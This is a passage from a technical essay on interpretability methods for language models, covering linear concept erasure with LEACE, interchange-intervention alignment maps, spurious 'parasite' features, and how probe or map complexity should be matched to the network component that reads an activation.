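| Part of speech, 45 classes | 12.3 (56.5) | 14.6 (4.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 61.9 (89.7) | 73.0 (90.2) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the repeated experiment, erasing random directions did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties, so much of the original damage was probably unrelated to the property being erased. LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12 directions, and erasing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

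The small drops under LEACE could mean that BERT needs these properties less than the 2020 results suggested, or that it still gets them from information LEACE leaves behind. In a relevant test, Elazar and colleagues hid 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks and had BERT predict them. BERT predicted nouns or verbs in 200 cases before erasure and 3,982 after it. About two thirds of the predictions were still not nouns or verbs, even though INLP had removed hundreds of directions. Leftover information about parts of speech may explain some of this, though other cues could also favour function words.

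Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech throughout larger models, in a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the input of the first block, erase, run the block, fit LEACE on the result, and continue in this way to the last block. Whatever one block rebuilds in linear form, the next erasure removes. The loss is in bits per byte of text, so lower is better:

| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
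|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

This is strong evidence that these models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. But the LLaMA models still did much better than that predictor, and the experiment doesn't show whether any of their remaining ability depends on part of speech.

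*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the best evidence for the linear-readout view. It erases linearly readable syntax from transformers trained on translation and on turning sentences into logical forms, and concludes that most of the syntactic information they use is linear. Single-word translation, which needs no syntax, got only slightly worse, so the erasure did not simply break the model. If nonlinear codes for syntax could have replaced the erased information, the models should have performed better.

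### Recovery and collateral damage

When a researcher erases a variable at only one layer, later layers can rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech, which had 12 categories, at one BERT layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they erased it at one of the first seven layers, the later probes came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

One explanation is that the activation still identifies the word, so a later layer can look up its part of speech. This would also explain why hiding the word made a difference. With the word hidden, probes on later layers had accuracies between 32.7% and 42.1% after erasure at the second layer, compared with 31.8% for guessing the most common class. Attention could restore the information too, by copying clues from other positions. The erasure also skipped BERT's special tokens, which may hold information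 about the whole sentence.

If a variable still influences the network after linear erasure, that is weak evidence of a nonlinear code. Suppose an earlier layer has written the exclusive-or of p and q along its own direction, so that the activation is (p, q, p xor q). LEACE sets the third coordinate to 0.5, but the next MLP can compute the exclusive-or again from p and q. The network can then keep using the variable even though LEACE erased a linear code.

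Erasure can also damage correlated variables. Suppose three quarters of cat texts are happy, but only a quarter of other texts are. Happiness then predicts whether a text is about cats, so LEACE has to change the happy value too. A happy text about cats ends up with a happy value of 0.75 instead of 1, and a happy text about something else ends up with 1.25. If the model then does worse, the cause may be the distorted happy value.

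*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports both problems. After LEACE removed a measure of how spread out an object looks, a linear probe could recover it within one attention layer, nearly as well as without erasure. Probe scores for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, fell by 0.105 early in the network and were still 0.054 lower after the encoder, where a control erasure lowered them by 0.011.

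To check for damage of this kind, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as extra input after erasure and retrained only the final prediction step. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did the same after LEACE, and accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties, so the prediction step had lost mostly the erased property. This check does not measure recovery. To limit recovery, a researcher could give the erased activation to a single reader, leave every other path unchanged, and test whether that reader's output still depends on the variable. This would stop other positions and later layers from supplying the variable, but the reader could still compute it from p and q.

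## What linear alignment maps accept in trained and untrained networks

Like an erasure test, an interchange intervention is meant to show whether a network uses a variable. A high IIA is evidence of use only if variables that the network doesn't use would score low. Unrestricted alignment maps fail this requirement, and linear maps can fail it too, although some researchers give the failure of unrestricted maps as their reason for using linear ones.

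### How an unrestricted map matches any algorithm

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, as they do in practice. It states that any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output without a tie.
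- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second assumption if it computes with exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a model with many tokens and few dimensions may have tokens that never score highest. They cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

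The "and" network from the first section illustrates the proof. We number its inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4.

1. Map the activation of input i to the point (i, i), so that each coordinate alone identifies the input.
2. Assign the algorithm's variable to the first coordinate. A swap then produces the point (source number, base number), such as (3, 2).
3. This point identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm outputs after the swap. No ordinary input produces (3, 2), so the map can send it back to any unused activation. Choose one at which the network gives the algorithm's output.
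4. Repeat this for every swap. The activations never run out, because each output has a whole region of them and there are only countably many swaps.

Suppose the algorithm stores p in V and outputs "V and q". The point (3, 2) combines V = 1 from the source (1, 0) with q = 1 from the base (0, 1), so the output should be true. The map sends this point to an activation where h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8.

Another algorithm could store the exclusive-or of p and q in V and output "q and not V". It gives the same answers on all four inputs, but after this swap it outputs false. To match that output, the map only has to send (3, 2) to an activation below the threshold instead. Both algorithms get an IIA of 100%, and the network contributes only activations that lead to "true" or "false".

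A linear map doesn't have this freedom. Once we know where it sends enough activations to span the space, we know where it sends every other point, including the points that swaps produce.

### Comparing two pairs of objects

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training does so on the task from the original DAS experiments, in which the network must judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. They used a three-layer MLP with 16 neurons per layer and an accuracy above 99%.

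One experiment compared orthogonal maps with nonlinear maps built from a reversible residual network. Each layer of the network adds a nonlinear function of one half of the vector to the other half, much like the map that found an exclusive-or in the first section. For an algorithm that computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the results, the orthogonal maps' IIA dropped substantially at the third layer, while the nonlinear maps' IIA was nearly perfect at every layer.

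We can explain the linear maps' drop by what follows the third layer. As Sutter and colleagues define the network, only a matrix and a softmax come after this last hidden layer, so the answer depends on a single linear score. After a linear swap, that score is the sum of one number that depends only on the source and another that depends only on the base. The answer should be "yes" when the source's first pair and the base's second pair are both equal or both unequal. This is the exclusive-or problem again, so such a sum can get at most three of the four combinations right.

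The linear map's low score makes sense here. Nothing after the third layer could compare the two relations, so the network must already have compared them. When a nonlinear map succeeds at the third layer, the map itself computes the comparison.

The nonlinear maps also did well on untrained networks. At the first hidden layer, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps improved gradually as the network trained.

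But the flexible maps did not match every algorithm. One algorithm copied the first object into a variable, and no type of map got much above 50% on it. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map, because further experiments suggested that the activations do contain the object's identity. Training can therefore fail to find the perfect map in the theorem.

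### Names in untrained language models

The second task used language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and it outputs the name that appears only once.

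Only the 160M and 410M models learned the task. Yet the nonlinear maps applied at the middle layer had perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31M and 70M models, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to reach.

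The 410M model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The IIA of linear maps roughly tracked the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

Linear maps seem to be the better tool because they succeed when the model does. However, Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map may also have learned part of the task itself. They lean towards thinking the variable is encoded linearly, but admit that they "cannot make this intuition formal". In earlier work, including the original DAS paper, causal abstraction methods also scored above chance on random models.

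The readout argument would have supplied the missing formal reason for using linear alignment maps. If later layers could use only linearly accessible variables, a linear map would succeed exactly when the model had a variable it could use. Since the argument fails for most components that read the representation, the practical advice is to decide case by case and use linear maps when there is reason to believe that the variable is linear. The linear map's own success can't be that reason.

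The flexible maps did poorly on one test. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map had a low IIA on the test set, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names rather than how the model handles names in general. Testing on new material is therefore a useful check on any alignment map, but linear maps can pass it for the wrong reasons.

### An inert neuron that controls a verb

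*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can appear to find a variable that the network doesn't use. For example, a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number could be given an extra neuron in a middle layer that is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it doesn't change the model's behavior. A linear alignment map can still use it to make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural.

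To see how, consider any invertible linear map that gives the variable one coordinate. Its swap has the form

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

The swap reads the variable's value with the vector r and writes it along the direction w, and the two must satisfy r · w = 1. In a rotation, r and w are the same vector, but in a general linear map they can differ.

Let the activation be (g, n), where g is the inert neuron and n controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. Suppose all the subjects are singular, with n = −1. A sentence about a man has the activation (−1, −1), and one about a woman has (1, −1). With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), swapping from the woman into the man gives

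(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 3)

and the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives (−1, −5), which keeps it singular. The map takes its value from a neuron that no reader uses and writes it where readers do look.

A rotation can do the same, but less easily. The best choice is the direction halfway between the two axes, which moves n by half the difference in g. Here that moves n from −1 to 0, which is the boundary. If the neuron encoded gender as −3 and 3, the rotation would move n to 2 and make the verb plural.

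The freedom that let a linear map change "cat" without changing "happy" therefore also makes spurious matches easier to find.

### What makes a feature parasitic

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a direction discriminative for a variable if the activation's dot product with it is above a positive threshold for every input where the variable is true and below the corresponding negative threshold for every input where it is false. Pushing the activation far enough either way along a steering direction changes the output predictably. An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction that has no causal connection with it in the model.

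They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two whenever the classes are far enough apart along the discriminative direction relative to the variation within each class. For rotations, the separation must also exceed the sum of the steering threshold and the largest activation along the steering direction, because a rotation can't amplify the separation.

The proofs also require the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, a condition the theorems don't list. The gender example doesn't meet this condition, because swapping between two sentences about women changes nothing and leaves the verb singular, while the invented algorithm requires a plural. The map therefore can't reach an IIA of 100% in this example, but it still controls the verb when the genders differ.

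The weakest part of the definition is "no causal connection", which Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave informal. They offer two conditions, either of which should usually be enough. The first is that the two directions concern unrelated properties of the text, such as the subject's gender and the verb's number. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the point at which steering changes the output.

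### Gender, carrying and sentiment

Real models have no added neurons, but they do have directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task. Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched for parasites using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, one of which the researcher swaps. They compared it with a one-dimensional rotation, the kind of map DAS uses.

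For the agreement task, they trained both maps to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The score is the change in the log of the odds between the two verb forms, measured on sentence pairs not used in training. In Pythia 1B, the more flexible map controlled the verb more strongly than the rotation did. The best scores in two other models were:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus two-dimensional linear map |
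|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.5 means the odds shift by a factor of about 12. For comparison, a map trained on genuine number agreement in Pythia 1B scored 4.3, a factor of about 74. So in GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary rotation did as well as the more flexible map at making gender control the verb's number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't settle whether that rotation found a parasite, though it is hard to see what else it could have found.

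The addition task is more worrying than the English one, for which nobody would propose the algorithm that was tested. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly. The hypothesis in a standard interpretability benchmark is that the model computes a variable for whether the ones digits add up to more than 9, and carries a 1 if they do. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which carries, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Replacing the base's variable with the source's should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did find one, and it worked best at layer 20.

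Three further results suggest that the success was spurious:

- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6% for each. No sensible algorithm for addition has a carry worth 3.
- The researchers moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map uses. Ordinary prompts lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, separated by carry along one diagonal. The answer rose or fell by 10 along the *other* diagonal. For genuine number agreement, by contrast, prompts already lay in the region for their own verb form.
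- Removing the whole plane from the activation lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average.

The removal result is only suggestive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing components. These results also don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it might be encoded nonlinearly. But a carry worth 3 passes the same test as a carry worth 10, so passing it is little evidence that Llama uses the benchmark's algorithm.

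The third example is sentiment, which the model should judge from the adjectives in sentences like "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the sentiment depend on the topic instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives didn't appear in training, the map shifted the odds by a factor of 37 when the topics differed.

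This parasitic map works on unseen words, whereas the nonlinear maps failed on unseen names. It uses one direction that separates food from entertainment and another that pushes the answer towards "positive", and both are real and general properties of the model's activations. The map is wrong only in connecting them, and testing it on new words doesn't reveal that error.

### Null spaces and the earlier dispute

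Makelov and colleagues described a related problem in 2024 and called it an interpretability illusion. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise it, the illusion requires two orthogonal directions. One separates the inputs but lies in the null space of the later computation, so it has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary with the inputs but would change the output if activated. Swapping activations along a direction between the two transfers the difference along the first to the second. Makelov and colleagues considered such an intervention unfaithful because it exploits the null space.

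Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space doesn't make an intervention wrong, because a network may write a variable in a direction that lies partly in the null space of its reader. They also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions.

Their main point holds in a simple case. Suppose a later layer reads only the first of two coordinates, and the network stores a variable z as (z, z). Replacing the component along the diagonal for z = 1 with the one for z = 3 gives (3, 3), which is correct, even though the layer ignores the change in the second coordinate. Now suppose the network stores z as (0, z), so the layer normally reads 0 whatever z is. The same swap turns (0, 1) into (1, 2), so the layer reads 1 instead of 0.

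The direction is identical in both networks, so we can't use its overlap with the null space to distinguish a correct alignment from an illusion. The networks differ in whether the reader's input varies with z on ordinary inputs.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the illusion as a special case of a parasite. A parasite's discriminative direction doesn't have to lie in a null space, and its steering direction doesn't have to be dormant. This makes parasites harder to detect, because the swapped activation may be one that the model reaches on other ordinary inputs, so checking whether it looks abnormal may reveal nothing.

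### Keeping a successful alignment informative

Step 4 of the readout argument excludes nonlinear maps because they may pick out variables that no later layer can use. The inert neuron shows that linear maps can also pick out such variables, by combining a direction that no reader uses with one that readers do use. Since a network can also use variables for which no linear map works, linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a map to match a variable that the network uses.

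Forbidding the map from taking values from directions in the readers' null space would exclude the inert neuron, but not every parasite. In a real language model, some readers use the subject's gender, for example to choose between "he" and "she", but not to choose between "is" and "are".

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, give a different reason for using linear maps, which doesn't depend on how layers read. They train a subspace without first writing an algorithm. The researcher specifies the possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce, and the model's own probabilities supply the training targets. They keep the map linear because, by the theorem above, success is weaker evidence when the alignment is nonlinear. They add that a linear swap is a projection, so its size can be compared with the changes that ordinary swaps cause.

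None of the objections to the readout argument apply to this reason, because it concerns how easily a map could succeed by accident. But it supports any sufficiently limited set of maps, of which linear maps are only the most familiar. It also doesn't address parasites, which need very little flexibility. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, a one-dimensional rotation has 4,095 adjustable numbers. Letting the reading and writing directions differ raises this to at most 8,190. The map for the carry was trained on 34,400 pairs, far too many for it to memorise, yet it also found carries worth 3.

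The method of Muratore and Mathis uses rotations, for which parasites are harder to find. Its benchmark includes the carry, which the researcher specifies by listing the two possible sums, with and without a carry. The researcher could just as easily list two sums that differ by 3. Running the method on such a nonsensical pair would show whether its successes depend on the variable the researcher had in mind.

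## Choosing the map by what the reading component can compute

The readout argument is correct that every reading component first applies a matrix to the activation, but it leaves out the computation that follows. If we include that computation, the rule becomes that a component can use a variable only if a component of that kind could compute it from the same activation. Under this rule, linear maps suit some reading components and are too narrow for others.

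Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that, to estimate how much information a component could extract, researchers should train a probe with the same architecture as the component. The last step of a language model is a matrix followed by a softmax, so the matching probe there is linear, but it may be nonlinear for other components.

### Information relative to a set of predictors

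Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to measure what a limited reader could extract. They start with a set V of allowed predictors, each of which takes an activation X and gives a probability for every value of a variable Y. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(Y) that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X

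H_V(Y) = the same when the predictor sees nothing

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last quantity is the usable information, in bits. It can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that predictors in V be able to ignore X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If Y is a number and V contains only linear predictors with a fixed error variance, usable information equals the R² of a linear regression multiplied by the variance of Y.

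Suppose the activation is two independent bits p and q, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The usable information in bits is:

| Variable | Predictors that see only p | A linear score of p and q, then a sigmoid | Any function of p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| p xor q | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The "and" of p and q is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Given only p, the answer is certain when p = 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when p = 1. That leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so a predictor that uses only p has 0.31 bits of usable information. A steep sigmoid of p + q − 1.5 removes nearly all the uncertainty. Linear predictors have no usable information about the exclusive-or because its two classes have the same mean activation.

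If an MLP layer now writes the exclusive-or along its own direction, the information usable by linear predictors rises from 0 to 1 bit. Mutual information stays at 1 bit, since no computation on X can increase it. Xu and colleagues compare this with decrypting a message, which adds no mutual information but makes the message much easier to use. This also explains how a linear probe's error can fall from layer to layer although no layer adds information about the input.

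### A probe shaped like an attention head

Pimentel and colleagues applied their principle to attention and syntax by probing for a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Their probe has query and key matrices like a real attention head, but these matrices start from random weights and are trained to predict the trees. The probe treats each word's attention weights as probabilities for the word it depends on. A tree's probability is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

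Suppose a probe parses the sentence "Dogs bark". An extra "root" item is added, and the word that depends on no other word attaches to it. The probe gives "dogs" a weight of 0.8 for attaching to "bark" and 0.2 for attaching to the root, and it gives "bark" a weight of 0.3 for attaching to "dogs" and 0.7 for attaching to the root. The weights in the correct tree, where "dogs" depends on "bark", multiply to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The weights in the only other tree multiply to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the probe gives the correct tree a probability of 0.56/0.62, or about 90%.

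A large nonlinear parser estimated the total syntactic information in an average English sentence at 31.2 bits. At each model's best layer, the attention-shaped probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa. It extracted far less from an untrained model with BERT's architecture. The pattern was similar for BERT in Basque, Turkish and Tamil.

When Pimentel and colleagues forced the query and key matrices to be identical, as some earlier syntax probes in effect did, the best English result was only 23 bits. A researcher using that probe would have underestimated by at least 5 bits what an attention head could read.

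But BERT's own heads may extract less than a head could. Pimentel and colleagues also put the attention weights of BERT's heads into the tree formula, and no single head's weights closely resembled the syntax trees. The heads may each use part of the syntax, or they may not use much of it.

### Which maps suit which reader

The same idea can limit which alignment maps are allowed. Sutter and colleagues define causal abstraction relative to a family of allowed maps, and Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a "suitable class" of translations, but both leave the choice of class to the researcher. Sutter, Yao and colleagues chose a rotation plus a two-dimensional linear map because the combination is barely more flexible than a rotation alone and its two dimensions are easy to plot. None of these choices depends on which component reads the activation.

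For GPT-2 small, choosing by reader would give these classes, with normalisation included before each read:

| Reader | What it can compute | Matching class |
|---|---|---|
| One head's value path, with attention weights fixed | up to 64 linear scores of one position | linear maps of rank at most 64 |
| One head's attention score | a sum of up to 64 products, each of one reading from the query position and one from the key position | product forms of two positions |
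| One MLP layer | weighted sums of 3,072 GELU neurons | one hidden layer |
| Unembedding | linear scores, then a softmax | linear maps |
| All remaining layers | nearly any function of the activations | almost no limit |

The readout argument is right for the value path, so the map there should be linear. The rank limit matters little for most variables, because a variable that is a single number needs only one direction.

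The natural map for the attention score covers two positions at once, like the earlier map from the bits (a, b) to (a, ab). The second coordinate of that map, ab, is the match that the head computes.

For an MLP layer, the map needs one hidden layer and an inverse. A rotation followed by one step of the reversible networks described earlier has both. The step splits the rotated activation into two parts, u and v, and maps (u, v) to (u, v + F(u)), where F is a network with one hidden layer. For the exclusive-or map in the first section, F needs only two neurons, because the extra term 10s(2 − s) equals 10 ReLU(s) − 20 ReLU(s − 1) when the inputs are bits.

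A one-hidden-layer map can succeed before any component has computed the variable, as in the exclusive-or example, so researchers should also report the result for a linear map. If the one-hidden-layer map works before an MLP layer and a linear map works only after it, that layer probably computed the variable.

### The rest of the network as the reader

In a standard interchange intervention, the reader is the whole remaining network, so the rule puts almost no limit on the map.

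The earlier worry about finding the model's answer in the prompt's embeddings then applies again. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the mutual information between the activations and a sentence's syntax tree is the same at every layer, as long as the activations still identify the sentence. An unrestricted probe would therefore give the same result at every layer and could not show where the model works out the syntax.

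They also object on practical grounds that if the probe were as large as all of BERT, its shortfall would mostly reflect imperfect training rather than missing information. The problem is worse for alignment maps, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any algorithm.

The principle therefore applies only to a particular reader, and only that reader should receive the swapped activation, as in the single-reader erasure test suggested earlier. It is best to choose the reader before fitting the map, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and searching all of them could easily turn up a good match by chance.

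One way to choose which reading component to study is activation patching, which copies activations from a run on a correct input into a run on a corrupted one and checks where this restores the answer. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*) used it on transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The models had to close nested brackets in the right order, so each closing bracket depended on the most recent bracket still open. At the closing bracket's position, patching before the second attention layer restored none of the answers and patching after it restored all of them, so the head in that layer is the reader to study.

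### What the trained weights read

A probe with fresh matrices shows what a head of that shape could read, but the trained head has only one value matrix. Suppose the stream holds p and q, and this matrix reads only p. A probe shaped like the value path gets 1 bit about q from the stream, while a probe on the head's actual values gets 0.

Researchers could test this difference as follows:

1. Normalise the activation as the model does and multiply it by the reader's trained input matrix.
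2. Apply the reader's own next step, then train a linear probe on the result. For a value path there is no nonlinear step, so the probe reads the 64 values directly. For an MLP layer, it reads the 3,072 neuron outputs. For an attention score there is little to train, because the score itself either follows the variable or doesn't.
3. Train a second probe of the same shape that learns its own input matrix. The gap between the two measures what the component could read but its weights discard.
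4. Repeat step 2 with a random input matrix, since random projections also preserve some information.

For an MLP layer, the probe has to come after the activation function, because the input matrix by itself discards almost nothing.

Sharma and colleagues' experiments show why the trained matrices matter. Linear probes could recover each position's nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the tree from the residual stream. Removing the probes' directions from the stream barely affected the model's accuracy at closing distant brackets. Preventing the head from attending to the matching bracket lowered that accuracy by about 97 percentage points, while blocking its attention to a random position lowered it by 1 point.

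This suggests that the model doesn't use depth or distance. But intervening on the queries and keys instead showed that both variables help direct the head's attention. One possible reason is that the query and key matrices read different directions in the stream than the probes do. The models are tiny, and the task depends on finding a single token, so the pattern may differ in larger models.

Other work uses the trained matrices in related ways. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* trained single attention heads on a retrieval task, found the query and key subspaces for each of two variables, and changed the variables within those subspaces. It recovered the correct number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions to represent them without superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the trained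 query and key matrices into parts, so that an attention score is a sum of interactions between pairs of parts.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) comes closest to combining this with an alignment. After finding a subspace that affects the model's answer, it projects each head's query and value weights onto the subspace and uses the size of the results to estimate how strongly the head reads from it. This checks the reading heads after the search, whereas the principle would use them to limit it. Large weights are also only a rough guide, because a head can have large weights in a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

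The reading component's input can also expose a parasite feature. When two inputs differ only in the variable, a correct swap should make the component's input look like the source's. In the earlier example of the inert neuron, the swap turned the activation for a man from (−1, −1) into (1, 3), where the second coordinate controls the verb. A component that picks the verb from that coordinate normally reads −1 for both men and women, so it should still read −1 after the swap, but it reads 3.

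This check works even if the reader also reads the gender coordinate, a case that null spaces alone could not settle. But it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable being tested, and some variables have no such pairs. For example, changing whether an addition carries requires changing the digits. A map that swaps the entire activation can also pass trivially, so a map should also have to succeed on ordinary pairs.

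### Control tasks and limits on complexity

Probing researchers also had to choose how flexible a method should be. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this by measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, a control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control, therefore estimates how much the activations contribute.

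On part-of-speech tagging, linear and bilinear probes were about as accurate as MLP probes and more selective. Bilinear probes use the same product form as attention scores. An MLP probe as wide as GPT-2 small's MLP layers would have about 2.4 million weights in its first matrix alone, so it could memorise a great deal.

An MLP may still be the right architecture for the probe, since a real MLP layer could also memorise which words have which tags. Control tasks test whether earlier layers made the variable easy to find, while the bottleneck principle concerns whether the next component could find it. A probe can therefore be poor evidence that earlier layers made the variable easy to find and still correctly show whether the next component could find it.

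Random labels are not a perfect control either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompting method reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, the method would be the worst of the probes compared, which contradicts another of the paper's tests. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A random tag depends on the identity of the word, which the activations can already contain.

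The control also has to test for the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier positions work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

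Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues applied control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024. The nonsensical carries in the parasite experiments can also serve as control tasks. The flexible map reached at least 96.6% on each of them, so its selectivity would be at most 3.4 percentage points even if it were perfect on the real carry.

Two other proposals try to account for probe complexity directly. In 2020, Pimentel and other colleagues suggested reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity instead of choosing a single probe. Voita and Titov proposed in the same year to measure description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Sending yes-or-no labels for 1,000 words takes about 1,000 bits with any probe if the labels are random, because there is no pattern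 to exploit, but far fewer if one direction in the activations gives the labels.

Both methods would also work for alignment maps, but neither determines how much complexity is acceptable. Sutter and colleagues remark that the probing literature never settled this. What the reading component can compute gives a reason to choose a particular limit, such as one hidden layer if the component is an MLP. A control task can then measure how much a map of that size would match by chance.
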